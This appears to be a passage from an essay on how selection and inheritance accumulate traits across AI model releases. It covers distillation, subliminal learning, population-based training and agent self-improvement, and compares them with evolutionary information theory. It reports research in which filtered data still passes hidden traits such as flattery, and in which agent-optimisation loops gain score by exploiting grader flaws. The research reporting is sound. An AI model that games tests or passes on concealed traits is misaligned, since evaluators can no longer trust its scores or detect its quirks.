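The most direct form of inheritance is continued training from the winner's weights, as in *Tulu 3*. Further training can overwrite some of the winner's traits, but others can last, as gender stereotypes partly did in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment.

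A developer can also merge the weights of several networks. This might combine useful traits that arose separately, as sexual reproduction can in a single descendant. Suppose one of ten candidates has stopped flattering users and another writes better programs. If the developer copies only one, she loses the other's improvement and has to wait for it to arise again, as an asexual population would.

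Merging does this unreliably, though. In Ji and colleagues' trials, even careful merging did only slightly better than picking one candidate that was good at both tasks.

### Training on the winner's outputs

A new network can also inherit traits through *distillation*, in which the new network (the student) learns from the answers of an older one (the teacher). If the teacher's answers flatter users, the student will probably learn to flatter them too. A developer can try to prevent this by removing the flattering answers.

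Filtering doesn't always work. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred cats continued sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked about its favourite animal.

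Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights that teacher and student shared. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the direction the teacher had moved, even if the outputs are about something else. They found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with the PolyPythias networks, which include runs of the same recipe with different seeds. They gave each teacher a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teacher generated, and compared them with control students trained by a teacher without the preference. They counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control, and measured how far those students exceeded their own controls.

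| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained network | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes transfer much stronger. In the last row, which compares runs with entirely different seeds, a few students changed a lot, by up to 61 points, but most changed little or not at all. In Pythia, the largest transfers between different networks often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

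The result changed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. Each student acquired some of the preference whether or not it shared a pretraining run with its teacher, and students from the teacher's run had no consistent advantage. The training text didn't mention the animal, but the teacher gave animal words higher probabilities. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues removed these words from the calculation, and the transfer fell sharply.

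Subliminal learning may also depend on how the developer trains the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when training and testing used the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when the test had no instructions. The original model named them in 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. Their different model and different way of giving the teacher its preference may explain the disagreement.

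Suppose a developer uses her chosen network to write training data for a successor, and the network has a quirk she hasn't noticed. If the successor starts from the same pretrained weights, the quirk may pass on even if she removes every visible sign of it from the data. If the successor starts from new random weights, filtered text like these number sequences should pass on much less of the quirk, though richer text may pass on more. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

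### Keeping the recipe

A developer who keeps only the training recipe loses the advantage of a lucky random seed, just as beans in Johannsen's pure lines did not inherit the advantage their parent got from a lucky position on the plant. Improvements to the recipe carry over, and other laboratories can adopt them by reading about the method, without seeing the weights it produced.

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that this process explains much of the field's success. They treat the papers and programs published each year at a large conference as one generation. The field has variation, heredity and differential survival, because methods differ, later papers borrow features from earlier ones, and some features spread while others disappear. For example, ReLU, a function for calculating a unit's output, became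 common while an older one, tanh, declined.

On this account, a neural network benefits from two kinds of information. One comes from its training data, and the other comes from decades of research into which methods work, which reaches the network through the design of the training procedure. Training is part of "development", the process that turns a written description into a finished model.

Kaznatcheev and Kording also try to explain why the field improved so quickly. In 2002, Kording had to write one piece of code to calculate a network's error and another for the slopes of that error. If he changed one without correctly changing the other, training failed. By 2022, standard software calculated the slopes automatically, so a researcher could try a new idea by changing one piece of code. Similarly, in biology, a change that lets one part of an organism adjust automatically to another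 makes useful mutations more likely.

Kaznatcheev and Kording's argument supports an evolutionary loop around gradient descent, but what is inherited in that loop is the recipe. Seeds can still affect the loop, because a lucky run can give a poor method a high score. That score may persuade others to adopt the method, even though the luck won't carry over to their runs. The account is also only qualitative. They don't estimate how heritable any feature is, and they leave open whether the evolving units are papers, programs or the scientists who write them.

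### Population-based training

Developers have also built systems to repeat selection and pass on the winners' weights. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 networks side by side. The system periodically compared their scores. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth copied the weights and settings of a randomly chosen network in the top fifth. The system then raised or lowered each copied setting by about 20%, and training continued.

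Population-based training scored higher than training the same number of networks separately, with randomly chosen settings, and keeping the best. It raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both.

Some of this improvement came from networks that happened to explore well early in training and were soon copied many times, so the rest of the population benefited from their discoveries. This fits the evolutionary argument closely, because chance differences arise between runs, selection favours some of them, and copying the weights passes them on.

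One image-generation experiment began with 45 pairs of networks, covering nine combinations of settings with five seeds each, and allowed copying up to 200 times. If every pair followed the copying rule at the same moment, the top fifth would double, the bottom fifth would disappear and the rest would stay as they were. By the average measure, the KL divergence, this selection would amount to 0.4 bits per round, or about 80 bits over 200 rounds. Choosing one finished pair from 45 supplies at most 5.5 bits.

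The 80 bits probably overestimate useful selection, because close relatives differ little and their ranking may be due to luck. But at least part of the improvement was real. Jaderberg and colleagues selected on one measure of image quality and reported a rise from 6.45 to 6.89 on a related one.

Repeated selection can also lead to a poor result. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that the method is greedy, meaning it favours whatever scores best now. People who set step sizes by hand often keep them large for much of training and reduce them later. Smaller steps may improve the score sooner, so the population can adopt them too early and end up with a lower score than a network trained on a good hand-made schedule. This doesn't always happen. Jaderberg and colleagues beat a heavily tuned schedule in machine translation, though larger populations gave them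 more reliable results because a small one could lose its variety too soon.

### Iterative RandOpt

RandOpt, the guessing method from *Neural Thickets*, makes one round of random changes to a pretrained model and combines the answers of the best resulting models by a vote. *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) instead trains the original model on the written reasoning of the best models, then starts the next round of random changes from the trained model. The result is a single network, so answering a question no longer requires fifty models.

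After four rounds, OLMo 3 Instruct with 7 billion weights scored 92.87% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same computation. The post also reports that the method beat PPO and GRPO at equal computation, but gives no scores for them.

The number of bits of selection this involved is hard to estimate because the post doesn't state how many candidates there were in each round. If each round kept 50 of 5,000, as in the one-round experiments, four rounds would supply at most about 1,600 bits. The successor might absorb much less, since it learns only from the winners' answers.

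Gradient descent is also essential, because it transfers what the winners do into the next model. Gan and Isola describe this step as equivalent to rewarding answers from selected networks and ignoring answers from rejected ones. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen teachers would show how much selection contributes. That comparison is particularly important here because Dufour and colleagues found that, for this model, voting without selection did nearly as well as one-round RandOpt on two other mathematics tests.

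### When the selector can't recognise an improvement

Repeated selection makes no progress if the test can't distinguish better candidates from worse ones. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in systems for improving AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, such as working in a computer's command line. These systems leave the model's weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrite its instructions, notes or surrounding software, keeping the versions that score higher. The experiments therefore test repeated selection on text and software, not on seeds.

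Better versions did exist in one experiment, where a model wrote 100 sets of advice for an agent. The agent succeeded on 49.2% of test tasks with the average set and 57.5% with the best. But choosing between two sets by one attempt at a task identified the better one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Asking another language model to judge the attempts didn't help.

The errors then built up over several rounds. Zeng and colleagues followed 16 improvement runs whose recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When they retested every version eight times per task, the real changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The systems had repeatedly accepted versions that scored well by luck. Runs that began with identical instructions drifted further and further apart.

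Some reported improvements were much larger, but many came from flaws in the tests. A single sentence, often an instruction to use the only answer format the grader accepted, typically reproduced 90% of the gain. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Selection could pick out these tricks because they raised the score on many tasks at once. A developer who uses the same flawed test for every release could accumulate tricks in the same way.

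Gains can add up over repeated rounds even when the test makes random errors. For normally distributed scores, the real gain in each round is proportional to the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is 0.22 for a test with 5% reliability, like the one for Jordan's image classifiers. Choosing the best of ten candidates in each of ten rounds with this test would gain 3.4 standard deviations of real quality, provided that the winners passed everything on and new variation kept arising. Choosing the best of a thousand candidates once, with a perfect test, would gain only 3.2.

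In the agent experiments, the correlation between a single score and a candidate's quality was 0.054. With a correlation that low, the same ten rounds would gain about 0.8 standard deviations, and this gain could disappear if new versions were on average slightly worse than their predecessors. Zeng and colleagues tested the selection step on only one set of command-line tasks. They also mention that repeated selection has steadily improved computer programs where scoring is exact, such as by speeding up code for graphics chips.

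### How fast does biological evolution gain information?

Natural selection also gains information slowly. In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how much growth a population misses, over all generations, while a better version of a gene replaces a worse one. The population misses this growth because some members still carry the worse version. Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a short derivation.

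Suppose carriers of the better version have a small advantage *s*, and a fraction *p* of the population carries it. The population then misses about *s*(1 − *p*) of its possible growth in each generation, while *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the second gives a cost of 1/*p* for each unit of increase in *p*. Adding this up from the starting fraction *p*₀ to 1 gives

total cost = −ln *p*₀, or log2(1/*p*₀) bits

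The advantage *s* cancels out of the total because stronger selection takes more bits per generation but finishes sooner. A gene version that 5% of the population carries takes 4.3 bits to spread to everyone, and one that starts at one in a million takes 19.9 bits. The same formula gives the number of bits a developer needs to select a trait that a fraction *p* of her runs have. In real populations, sexual reproduction and interactions between versions of a gene change the exact figure.

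In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) used this cost to estimate how quickly evolution gains information. He put the typical cost at 0.199 per generation in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.29 bits. From this he estimated that animals had gained roughly 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago.

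A developer who picks the best of ten runs applies 2 bits of selection on average, about seven times Kimura's rate per generation. Evolution accumulates more because it has many more rounds. At 2 bits per round, the developer would need 50 million rounds to accumulate 100 million bits, and every winner would have to pass its gains on to the next round.

Chance limits evolution too. In a finite population, a useful version of a gene can disappear because its few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Fruit of Preterition compares this to noise on a communication line, which reduces how much information gets through. Much of selection also removes harmful mutations rather than producing anything new. A developer faces the same problem if further training damages her model's existing abilities, since some of her later choices will only restore them.

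### What could a laboratory accumulate?

Suppose a laboratory makes ten releases and chooses each from ten candidates. The number of candidates is assumed, but it is roughly in line with the numbers in *Tulu 3* and Google's private tests. The total effect of selection depends much more on what each release inherits than on the number of candidates.

| What each release inherits | Choice at each release | Most bits behind the tenth release |
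|---|---|---|
| The same recipe, with new random weights | 1 of 10 seeds | 3.3 |
| Half of what earlier choices achieved | 1 of 10 runs | 6.6 |
| Weights, with new pretraining every five releases | 1 of 10 runs | 16.6 |
| Weights from every earlier release | 1 of 10 runs | 33.2 |
| Weights from every earlier release | 1 of 27 runs | 47.5 |
| The winning recipe, with new random weights | 1 of 14 recipes | 38.1 |

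The second row is a rough model of partial inheritance, such as distillation into a new network. If each release keeps half of what earlier choices achieved, the total levels off at 6.6 bits. The row with 27 runs uses the number of private models that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta, as if they had all been runs competing for one place. The last row uses the fourteen data mixtures listed in *Tulu 3* and assumes researchers keep finding new recipes to compare.

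All these totals are tiny compared with the billions of bits that pretraining supplies, but they could determine several underspecified traits. Selecting for a trait that 30% of runs have takes 1.7 bits, so ten choices could determine up to 19 such traits if each release starts from the previous one's weights and the tests measure each trait accurately.

The most doubtful assumption is that the weights carry over through all ten releases, because a laboratory may pretrain a new model with a different design partway through. A better recipe transfers to the new model much more easily than a chance trait does, so over many years a laboratory probably accumulates more by choosing recipes than by choosing seeds.
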